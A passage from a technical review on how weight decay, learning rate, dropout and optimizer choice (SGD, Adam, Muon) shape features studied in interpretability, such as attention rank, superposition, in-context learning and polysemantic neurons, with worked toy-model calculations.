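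Kobayashi and colleagues then trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, varying the decay on the attention weights separately. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. Stronger decay considerably reduced the rank of the query-key product. It also reduced the rank of the value-output product, which determines what a head writes to the residual stream. Performance hardly changed, so the rank of the attention matrices in these models is an artifact of how they were trained. With the decay on the feed-forward weights fixed at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without decay on attention, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25.

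In Llama 2 7B, the matching rows of the query and key matrices have nearly equal norms, as the theory predicts. This suggests that weight decay acts on the nuclear norm in large models too, but it doesn't show how much weight decay lowers the rank.

At the usual strength, weight decay may not lower the rank of attention matrices much. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models and found that the default decay of 0.1 left the attention matrices close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-output product nearly full rank. These models reached their best validation loss at 0.6, so 1.0 is not an unreasonable setting. The two papers used different architectures, data and model sizes, and neither explains why their results at 0.1 differ.

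A researcher who finds that an attention head compares tokens along only a few directions should check the model's weight decay setting before concluding that the head's task is simple.

### The toy model of superposition

Superposition depends on what a model gains from an extra feature and what it loses when features overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a model small enough to calculate both. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

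h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of trainable constants. The loss weights each feature's error by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls when a feature gets a direction of length 1, and the second rises when directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more than m features never has a net benefit. ReLU changes this tradeoff because it sets negative overlaps to zero.

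Suppose a model represents two equally important features in one dimension, h, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h is 1 and the output before ReLU is (1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which is correct. The second feature works the same way with h = −1. The model fails only if both features are active, because they cancel in h.

If each feature is active with probability p, this arrangement has an average loss of p²/3. Representing only the first feature and always guessing the average for the second instead gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, the losses are 0.003 with superposition and 0.031 without it. At p = 1, they are 0.33 and 0.08, so superposition is much worse when features are always active.

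Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on sparsity when they trained the model on five features in two dimensions, varying only the sparsity of the data. When all features were always active, the model represented the two most important at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

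### Weight decay as a control on superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied weight decay while keeping the data fixed. They used nearly the same toy model, with 1,000 features, 10 to 100 dimensions and feature frequencies proportional to 1/rank. They trained it with a version of AdamW modified to allow negative weight decay, which pulls each feature's vector toward length 1 instead of toward zero.

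After training, most feature directions had a length close to 0 or 1, so a feature counted as represented if its direction was longer than ½. With negative or very small weight decay, the model represented nearly all the features. With larger positive decay, it represented about as many features as it had dimensions. This held for various frequency distributions.

A rough calculation shows why decay removes the less important features first. Ignore overlaps and add an L2 penalty of (γ/2)‖Wᵢ‖² to the first sum in the formula above. The best length then satisfies

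‖Wᵢ‖² = 1 − γ/(4Iᵢ)

and is zero for any feature whose importance is below γ/4. Common features lose a little length, while rare ones, which contribute little to the loss, disappear. AdamW won't follow this formula exactly, but it should produce a similar cutoff.

Superposition in the toy model doesn't meet the definition of a training artifact, because models with more superposition had lower loss. Strong weight decay removes superposition and makes the model worse.

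For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as its direction. In four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they found strong superposition, with an average squared overlap between rows of roughly 1/m. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions must reuse dimensions to score every token separately, and random directions in m dimensions have the same average squared overlap. The result also covers only the last matrix, not the features in the middle layers that interpretability researchers mostly study.

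Ordinary weight decay doesn't eliminate superposition from the unembedding matrix. Liu and colleagues did not study the reason but suggest the loss function may be responsible. A language model has to lower the scores of rare tokens when they would be wrong, and it can't do that if those tokens' rows in the matrix are all zeros. The researchers expect weight decay to reduce superposition in language models somewhat, but did not train any to check.

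The closest evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Han and colleagues trained probes to recognize the sentiment of movie reviews and the topic of news articles. Probes on models with stronger weight decay were generally more accurate, at every layer and in all five groups of models. This was true even in a group trained on seven times as much text as usual, where stronger decay made the model slightly worse at prediction (validation loss rose from 2.61 at a decay of 0.1 to 2.62 at 0.3). Better overall performance therefore doesn't explain the improvement in the probes.

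Weight decay's effect on linear probe accuracy could come from less interference from rare features, lower-rank attention, or the reduced overfitting that Han and colleagues also measured. Whatever the cause, comparing probe accuracy between two models can mislead if their developers used different weight decay settings.

### Does in-context learning last?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use examples in a prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers often attribute it to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that this ability can disappear if training continues long enough.

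The researchers trained 12-layer transformers with Adam on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight images with labels, followed by one image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the model could copy the label from them. But each character also had the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize it instead. To measure in-context learning, they relabeled the characters 0 and 1 at random, which made the memorized labels useless.

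In-context learning appeared early and then faded over as many as 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the decline began. An L2 penalty slowed the decline, and at suitable strengths in-context learning lasted to the end of training. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning also faded, and the model didn't memorize the labels either.

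Singh and colleagues infer that copying from context takes smaller weights than memorizing thousands of labels. This is the efficiency argument from grokking, applied to a different pair of circuits. To test where the effect comes from, they applied weight decay to one part of the model at a time. In-context learning lasted longer with decay on the feed-forward layers, where earlier work had located memorized facts, but not with decay on the attention layers.

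Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. In their smaller transformer, in-context learning faded when they regularized the attention layer more heavily than the feed-forward layers. They explained this with a model in which an attention head and a feed-forward network independently add to the score of the right answer. Let w be the strength of the head's contribution once it has learned to copy. The loss is then approximately

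L ≈ c·e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

where c shrinks as the feed-forward network memorizes the labels, and λ is the penalty on the head. Setting the slope to zero gives w·eʷ = c/λ. If c/λ is 1,000, the best w is about 5.2. Once memorization has reduced c/λ to 1, the best w is only 0.57, so the penalty gradually removes a head that the model no longer needs. If λ is zero, w keeps growing and in-context learning never fades.

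| Study | Regularization | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | None | Fades |
| Singh and colleagues | Moderate L2 penalty on all weights | Lasts |
| Singh and colleagues | Decay on attention only | Fades |
| Singh and colleagues | Decay on feed-forward layers only | Fades less |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Heavier on attention | Fades |
| Nguyen and Reddy, theory | None | Lasts |

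Most of these results are consistent with a penalty weakening whichever strategy relies on the penalized weights. They do conflict on what happens without regularization, probably because the theory treats the two strategies as independent, while in a deeper transformer they may compete for the same parts of the network.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found such competition in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. After in-context learning had faded, the model still needed the right label in the context, but it used memorized associations to choose which label to copy. The second-layer induction heads barely changed, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of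 training into earlier versions of the model, each version behaved much as before, except very early in training. A model can therefore keep its induction heads after losing this form of in-context learning, and a researcher who checks only for the heads would miss the loss.

The same study showed that in-context learning persisted without a change in regularization when one of the images in the context was an exact copy of the image to be labeled. This held in both the small model and a 12-layer one. An exact copy is easier to match than another drawing of the same character, so memorizing labels no longer had an advantage. Whether in-context learning lasts therefore depends on training choices such as regularization for some data but not for others.

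It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested whether saved checkpoints of BERT-style models could infer a word's part of speech from its context. One form of this ability fell to chance early in training, and another declined much more slowly. But the checkpoints were all trained with the same weight decay, so they can't show whether weight decay affects the decline. Natural text also contains a huge number of rare words, and in the experiments with handwritten characters, having more classes or moderately uneven class frequencies delayed the decline.

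### Dropout and backup heads

When researchers delete a component to see what it does, other components sometimes make up for the loss. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 while studying how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead.

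Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout may cause this redundancy, since OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with it. This is plausible because a model with a backup connection is less likely to fail when dropout disables one. If dropout disables each connection 10% of the time, a model with one connection for a task fails at it 10% of the time, but a model with two independent connections loses both only 1% of the time. Training with dropout should therefore favor redundant connections.

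*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained without any form of dropout can still compensate for deleted layers. When the researchers deleted a whole attention layer, another attention layer often contributed more to the score of the most likely next token. Dropout is therefore not necessary for this kind of self-repair, although it may still strengthen it. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without dropout and comparing how much of each deleted head's effect comes back.

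*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads in several model families and sizes, using ordinary text from the training distribution. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect, which doesn't look much like the behavior of dedicated backups.

They identified two mechanisms, and neither requires a spare copy of the deleted head. The simpler one is the final normalization layer, which divides the residual stream by its length. Suppose a head contributes a vector of length 3, and everything else adds up to a perpendicular vector of length 4. The total length is 5, so normalization scales the rest to 4/5. If the head is deleted, the total length is 4 and the rest is scaled to 1, an increase of 25%. If the rest of the stream also supports the right answer, that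 answer's score partly recovers, even though no other component has changed its behavior.

The other mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 2 to a token's score and these neurons subtract 0.5 in response, deleting the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1.5. McGrath and colleagues also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token, which fits this mechanism.

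GPT-2 has backup heads, but there is little evidence that dropout causes self-repair in general. Self-repair makes deletion experiments harder to interpret however the model was trained, because the drop in performance can understate what a component normally contributes.

### Neurons that respond to several features by accident

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. If superposition were the only cause, we would not expect to find such neurons in a wide enough network.

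Victor Lecomte and colleagues found another way neurons can become polysemantic, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), random initial weights can place several features closest to the same neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones.

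An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of absolute values, pushes each feature onto a single neuron. Suppose a feature's direction must have length 1. If it is spread evenly over four neurons, with a value of 0.5 on each, the absolute values sum to 2, compared with 1 if it lies on a single neuron. The feature most likely ends up on the neuron that responded to it most strongly at the start. If two features start out strongest on the same neuron, both may end up there. In the toy model of superposition, they can stay if they use the neuron with opposite signs, because ReLU then removes the interference.

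Making a network wider reduces how often features share a neuron by chance, but doesn't eliminate it. If 1,000 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about 500 pairs of features will share a neuron. With 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs still will. In both cases, roughly half of these pairs will have opposite signs.

Dropout probably discourages a network from concentrating a feature in a single neuron, since it penalizes relying on one unit. An L2 penalty favors neither concentrating the feature nor spreading it out, because the penalty on a direction of length 1 is the same however many neurons the direction covers.

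Polysemantic neurons alone therefore don't show that a network has too few dimensions for its features. According to the review, one would also need to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions. A different penalty or starting point could remove accidental sharing with little loss, whereas removing true superposition means giving up features.

### Training models to have readable circuits

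Researchers can also choose training constraints to make a model easier to understand. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Weight decay can't do this by itself, because multiplying a weight by a number slightly below 1 makes it smaller but never zero.

For each of a set of simple tasks, pruning removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it. Models with sparser weights also had sparser activations in the residual stream.

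Even single weights can be meaningful in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether researchers could explain what individual weights do in four models: a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense 70-million-parameter Pythia. They could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the dense ones. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

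The small size of these circuits fits the definition of a training artifact, because dense models reach a similar pretraining loss without such small circuits. The circuits could still be a useful guide to ordinary models, since a sparse model might carry out the same steps as a dense one with fewer connections. But it might also use a different method that needs few connections, and comparing losses can't distinguish these cases.

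Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models. For an existing dense model, they trained a sparse model along with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The training objective also required hybrids of the two models to perform well on the pretraining task. For example, a hybrid might run some layers of the sparse model, translate the resulting activations, and run the remaining layers of the dense model.

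If the hybrids work well, the two models must hold much of the same information at the same depth, but they could still compute it differently within a layer. For example, the clock and pizza networks for modular addition both place numbers on circles, so a linear map could translate between their embeddings, but they combine the two numbers by different rules. Training the models together also teaches the sparse model to be translatable, so it may resemble the dense model more than an independently trained sparse model would.

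Interventions would give stronger evidence. A researcher could use the sparse circuit to predict the effect of changing a particular feature, translate that change through a bridge, and check the prediction against the dense model's output. Testing the steps inside a layer would require inputs for which two plausible methods would produce different outputs, such as the pairs of nearly opposite numbers that make a pizza network less confident.

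## How the learning rate changes feature geometry

The learning rate can change how many neurons are active on a given input and whether a neuron responds to one feature or many, even though it adds nothing to the loss, unlike a sparsity penalty. It also affects outlier dimensions and attention sinks. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained with SGD, so it is uncertain how much applies to language models trained with Adam.

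### How large steps rule out some solutions

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit its data perfectly in many ways. All these solutions have zero loss, but the loss rises more steeply around some of them than around others. Suppose that near a solution the loss is ½λd², where d is the distance from the solution in some direction and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λd, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

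d ← (1 − ηλ)d

The distance shrinks only if ηλ is below 2. With η at 0.1, each step multiplies d by −0.5 at a solution with a curvature of 15 and by −1.5 at one with a curvature of 25, so gradient descent can settle only at the first. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that during full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature often rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to that value. They called this limit the edge of stability.

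Going past the limit doesn't always make training diverge, because the curvature changes as the weights move. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, give an example with a single weight θ. The model predicts θ²x and the right answer is x, so gradient descent follows

θ ← θ + γθ(1 − θ²), where γ = ηx²

If γ is below 1, θ settles at the solution, 1. If γ is 1.2, θ ends up jumping between about 0.73 and 1.14. The paper proves that for γ between 1 and 1.25 this jumping never stops, even if x is random at each step. The loss therefore stays within a fixed band above zero until someone lowers the learning rate. The paper calls this loss stabilization and argues that the network keeps changing in useful ways while it lasts.

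### How noise removes unneeded weights

Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that a noisy SGD step is the same as a full-batch step with random errors added to the labels, and that the variance of these errors is proportional to the loss. The noise therefore disappears when small steps let the loss fall to zero, but persists when large steps keep the loss high.

The noise moves each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the output. A diagonal linear network, which gives each input xᵢ two weights and multiplies them, is the simplest place to see what this does:

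f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢxᵢ

The effective weight of input i is βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The slope of the output is vᵢxᵢ for uᵢ and uᵢxᵢ for vᵢ, so a random label error changes a pair of weights like this:

u ← u + εv
v ← v + εu

Here ε is a random number that grows with the learning rate and the size of the error. Suppose u and v are both 1, and ε is 0.1 at one step and −0.1 at the next. Both weights go to 1.1 and then to 0.99, so β falls from 1 to 0.98 although the two values of ε sum to zero. After 100 such pairs of steps, β is down to 0.13. If ε were ten times smaller, β would be 0.98 after the same number of steps. If the network stored β as a single weight, the errors would cancel and β would not shrink.

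If the predictions depend on an input, the gradient pushes its β back up. Nothing pushes back for an input that the network doesn't need. For example, take three training examples with four inputs each:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The effective weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1) both fit these examples perfectly, and so does any weighted average of the two. Gradient descent on an ordinary linear model that starts from zero finds (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which uses every input. In the diagonal network, if each u is equal in size to its matching v, the variance of the noise is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of β. That sum is 1 for the sparse solution (1, 0, 0, 0), 1.5 for the solution that uses every input, and 3 for (0, 1, 1, 1). The weights drift toward the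 sparse solution, where the noise is smallest.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this with 200 inputs, of which only 20 mattered, and 80 training examples. They used large steps for the first 10%, 30% or 50% of training. The longer this phase lasted, the fewer inputs the network used and the lower its test loss was. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps also bounced, but it found a much less sparse solution and its test loss didn't improve, so large steps are not enough without noise. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) also found that noise helps. Adding random label errors for the first 1,000 steps slowed training a lot but led to a much better solution than plain SGD found.

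### Sparser activations in image classifiers

Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that noise simplifies deeper networks in a similar way. To check, they trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on three datasets of small images, using SGD without weight decay. They measured the share of a layer's neurons that are active on an average training image, counting neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Near the output, typically 50–60% of the neurons were active after training with small steps and 10–20% after training with large ones.

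This difference doesn't meet the definition of a training artifact, because the networks did not perform equally well. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. In a related architecture, small steps also left the early and middle layers close to their random starting values, as in lazy training. So the activations may be dense partly because the networks trained with small steps had learned few features. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the better accuracy.

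Sparser activations probably don't cause all of the gains from higher learning rates. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained most of their image classifiers until the networks fitted every training example. Raising the learning rate improved both test accuracy and the networks' ability to work after losing some of their neurons. The activations became sparser only at still higher learning rates, so sparsity can't explain the earlier gains.

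Barsbey and colleagues also found that the learning rate affects which features a network relies on. In one dataset of handwritten digits, a digit's color indicates the right answer in 97.5% of the training images but is useless in the test images. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied more on shape. For a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, the learning rate changed test accuracy by about 31 percentage points.

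They attribute this to confident mistakes. Large steps make the logits grow quickly early in training, when the network still relies on color. Suppose the answer that the color suggests has a logit 1 higher than the alternative. The 2.5% of images with a misleading color then account for about 10% of the total loss. If the gap grows to 5, they account for about 95%, so the gradient comes almost entirely from images that the network can only classify correctly by using shape.

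However, higher learning rates don't always make networks more selective. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) measured how many input features a network depends on, using image classifiers and an artificial task with known features. The number fell as the initial learning rate rose to slightly above the highest rate at which training converges. At still higher rates, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn useful features. This study also used SGD.

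### Sparse features or dead neurons

Large steps can also reduce activity by switching neurons off for good. Colgan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Optimization and Feature Learning for High-Dimensional Time Series Datasets*, trained networks to recognize noise in a gravitational-wave detector from tens of thousands of sensor readings. They used Adam. Their simplest nonlinear model had one hidden layer of 100 feature maps, each of which produced a single number and so amounted to a neuron. Many of these were zero on the entire training set:

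| Initial learning rate | Feature maps that were ever nonzero | Best validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.0% | 0.288 |
| 0.002 | 12.2% | 0.261 |
| 0.02 | 9.3% | 0.251 |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 0.233 |

The percentages are averages over the runs that reached an acceptable loss. In a 13-layer network, the percentage also fell, from 36.7% at a learning rate of 0.00025 to 17.8% at 0.002, though the network's best loss got slightly worse.

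Colgan and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU function, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A very large step can change a neuron's weights so much that its input is negative on every training example. The neuron's output and gradient are then always zero, so training on the loss can't reactivate it.

Adding batch normalization to the 13-layer network removed the trend. As the learning rate rose, the share of nonzero feature maps was 15.2%, 20.3%, 15.9% and 24.6%. We would expect this if dead neurons caused the trend, because batch normalization recenters each neuron's input over a batch of examples, so the input usually stays above zero for some of them.

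Dead neurons and sparse features mean different things for interpretability. Suppose 20% of a layer's 100 neurons are active on a typical image. This could mean that 80 neurons are dead and the other 20 respond to everything, or that each of the 100 responds to a different fifth of the images. The measure Andriushchenko and colleagues used would have the same value in both cases, but the neurons would be selective only in the second. Counting how often each neuron is active would distinguish the two.

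### One feature per neuron or many

The clearest evidence that the learning rate can select between equally good solutions comes from a toy model. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) projected 512 sparse features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained a network to recover them. The network had 1,024 neurons, enough for each feature to have its own. They tested the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

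Models trained with different learning rates reached nearly the same loss but solved the task in very different ways. With low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. The number of monosemantic neurons in this model is therefore a training artifact. The optimizer was LAMB, a variant of Adam that also rescales each layer's steps, so the effect is not limited to SGD.

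The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which help keep interference from activating them. A neuron with a bias of −0.3 stays off when overlap with other features gives it an input of 0.2, but it responds when its own feature gives it an input of 1. When Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1 and let them shrink slowly, the models became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, without a higher loss. So the learning rate matters here mainly because it affects which solution the network settles into early in training, and a different starting point can override that effect.

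This didn't fully carry over to a harder task, which required computing absolute values of differences between features. On that task, more monosemantic models had lower loss, and negative starting biases were not enough without a high learning rate or slower bias decay.

### Undertraining that looks like superposition

Training length can change the apparent geometry as much as the learning rate does. When Jermyn and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept growing well after the loss had leveled off. They suspect the model was still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the loss. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the features have reached their final arrangement.

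Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran into a more misleading case when repeating the toy-model experiments of Elhage and colleagues. Bal measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and the sum includes j = i. For directions of length 1, Dᵢ is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others and ½ if it shares its dimension with one opposite feature. Bal counted features with Dᵢ between 0.1 and 0.9 as superposed.

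One version of the model had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so no features had to share a dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features still counted as superposed when each was absent 95% of the time, and about 82% when each was absent 99% of the time. Bal then trained these models for 8,000 steps, and the superposition disappeared.

The model had not finished learning. At 99% sparsity, each feature appears in one example out of 100, so it appears only as often in 1,500 steps as an always-present feature would in 15. Random directions also look like superposition on this measure. In 20 dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions of length 1 averages 1/20, so Dᵢ is about 1/(1 + 19/20), or 0.51. That is almost the same as the value for a pair of opposite features, even though the model has learned nothing.

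Bal could spot the error because the right answer was obvious, but nobody knows how many features should share dimensions in a language model. Many of a language model's features are also very rare, and a low learning rate could cause the same problem as a short training run, since both leave rare features close to where they started. Researchers who compare learning rates after the same number of steps may therefore mistake slower learning for a different final geometry.

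### Does this carry over to Adam and language models?

There is theoretical support for a similar effect under Adam. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, analyzed what happens when a network has nearly fitted its training data but random label errors keep its weights moving. Earlier work had shown that SGD slowly reduces the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights in this situation. Li and colleagues proved that Adam instead reduces the sum of the square roots of these curvatures. For the diagonal network in the example with four inputs, these quantities are proportional to

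SGD: Σᵢ |βᵢ|
Adam: Σᵢ √|βᵢ|

Both sums are lowest at the sparse solution, where each equals 1. At the nearby solution (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the sum is 1.02 for SGD and about 1.29 for Adam. Adam therefore tends much more strongly to remove small leftover weights. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Adam recovered sparse solutions from fewer examples than SGD needed.

However, Adam's advantage depends on the coordinates. It did no better than SGD at matrix factorization, where the simple solution has low rank but not necessarily many zeros. Li and colleagues also cite a seemingly contrary result, that full-batch Adam with typical settings favors higher curvature, but that analysis covers a shorter period of training and leaves out the noise.

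The experiments with Adam broadly agree with the theory. Barsbey and colleagues got similar results when they replaced SGD with Adam, and when they used AdamW to fine-tune a vision transformer to classify photos of faces. Together with the results from the detector networks and the toy model, this makes it fairly likely that high learning rates also lead to sparser or more selective activations under Adam, at least in small networks and image classifiers.

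Language models differ in ways that could weaken the effect. They train on most of their text only once or a few times and never get close to zero loss, so the noise persists whether or not the steps are large. Their batches are also very large, which reduces the noise. Most current models use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so neurons are less likely to die in the way Colgan and colleagues describe.

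Direct measurements on language models are scarce. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a report on reasoning models with fewer than a billion parameters, includes a small comparison of learning rates. It uses RankMe, a score for how many directions a model's output vectors occupy. If σₖ are the singular values of a table of these vectors and pₖ is each one's share of their sum, the score is

RankMe = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

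Ten equally strong directions would give a score of 10. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after "mid-training", a later stage of training.

| Learning rate | RankMe | MMLU after pretraining | MMLU after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 7.81 | 27.50 | 27.55 |
| 0.001 | 14.22 | 26.87 | 29.02 |
| 0.002 | 20.19 | 27.67 | 33.95 |
| 0.004 | 21.98 | 27.92 | 36.31 |

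A tenfold higher learning rate nearly tripled the rank but hardly changed MMLU accuracy after pretraining. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the test could barely distinguish the models at that stage, and their similar scores don't show that they were equally good. The large differences after mid-training suggest that the models trained at higher learning rates had already learned more during pretraining. The low rank at a learning rate of 0.0004 could therefore be another case of undertraining. The report calls the study preliminary.

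The higher rank is consistent with the finding that large steps make activations sparser. If each input activates a different one of 100 neurons, only 1% of the neurons are active at a time, but the activations across all inputs span 100 directions. Sparse autoencoders could show whether the features themselves change, but apparently nobody has compared autoencoder features across language models that differ only in their learning rate.

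## What Muon and SGD learn differently from Adam

Like the learning rate, the choice of optimizer can affect which features a network relies on, and it affects the order in which the network learns them. SGD tends to learn one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Muon learns strong and weak features together, and Adam is often closer to Muon than to SGD in this respect.

Razvan Pascanu and colleagues argued in 2025 that optimizers change which solution a network finds as well as how fast it gets there. Interpretability researchers mostly study finished models, so the order of learning would matter little to them if every optimizer eventually reached the same solution.

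### Two features in a linear network

Take a linear network with two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, x₁ and x₂, whose correct outputs are 4x₁ and x₂. The network multiplies each input by a weight u and then by another weight v, so it has to learn a product of 4 for the strong feature and 1 for the weak one. Write σ for the current product uv and s for its target. Under gradient descent on the squared error, each weight grows in proportion to the other:

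u grows at the rate v(s − σ)
v grows at the rate u(s − σ)

If u and v start out equal, σ grows at the rate 2σ(s − σ). While σ is tiny, it grows exponentially, roughly as e^(8t) for the strong feature and e^(2t) for the weak one. The strong feature therefore finishes growing before the weak one has grown much.

Muon's updates don't depend on these differences in size. If the weights for the two features are on the diagonals of two 2 × 2 matrices, the gradients are diagonal too, and orthogonalizing them leaves only a 1 or −1 for each feature. Every weight then grows at the same constant rate until its feature is learned, so σ equals t² until it reaches s.

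Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, derive both growth curves. For a starting product of 0.001 under gradient descent and close to zero under the orthogonalized update, they give these values:

| Time | Gradient descent, strong feature | Gradient descent, weak feature | Orthogonalized, strong feature | Orthogonalized, weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
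| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

At time 2, gradient descent has learned all of the strong feature and 5% of the weak one. The orthogonalized update finishes learning the weak feature first, when it has learned only a quarter of the strong one. Because the two optimizers use different step sizes, only the order in which each one learns the features is meaningful.

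Gradient descent tends to pass through simpler solutions first, which Dragutinović and colleagues call a simplicity bias. This bias makes gradient descent slow, because the loss hardly falls while the next feature is still tiny.

Adam seems to lose this bias too. Dragutinović and colleagues note that a simplified Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, behaves exactly like the orthogonalized update in a diagonal network like this one. This is because Muon also keeps only the signs when the matrix is diagonal. In other networks the two updates differ, and it is much harder to work out how features grow under Adam.

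### Rare facts

In a language model, the strength of a feature depends partly on how often it appears in the training text. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a weight matrix as a store of facts, each linking an input vector to an output vector. In the paper's example, the input "the capital of France" and the output "Paris" are both (1, 0), while the input "the capital of Italy" and the output "Rome" are both (0, 1), so the identity matrix stores both facts.

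Suppose that 90% of the training examples are about France and 10% are about Italy. Leaving out the minus sign and a constant factor, the first gradient has these rows:

(0.9, 0)
(0, 0.1)

Gradient descent therefore learns the French fact nine times as fast at first. Muon replaces this matrix with the identity and learns both facts equally fast. So does the sign-only version of Adam.

But Adam's result depends on the facts lining up with the coordinates. If all the vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes

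(0.5, 0.4)
(0.4, 0.5)

Muon's update is still the identity. Keeping only the gradient's signs now gives a matrix of ones, which strengthens the French fact but not the Italian one. Real Adam averages gradients over many batches, so it probably won't fail to learn rare facts this completely.

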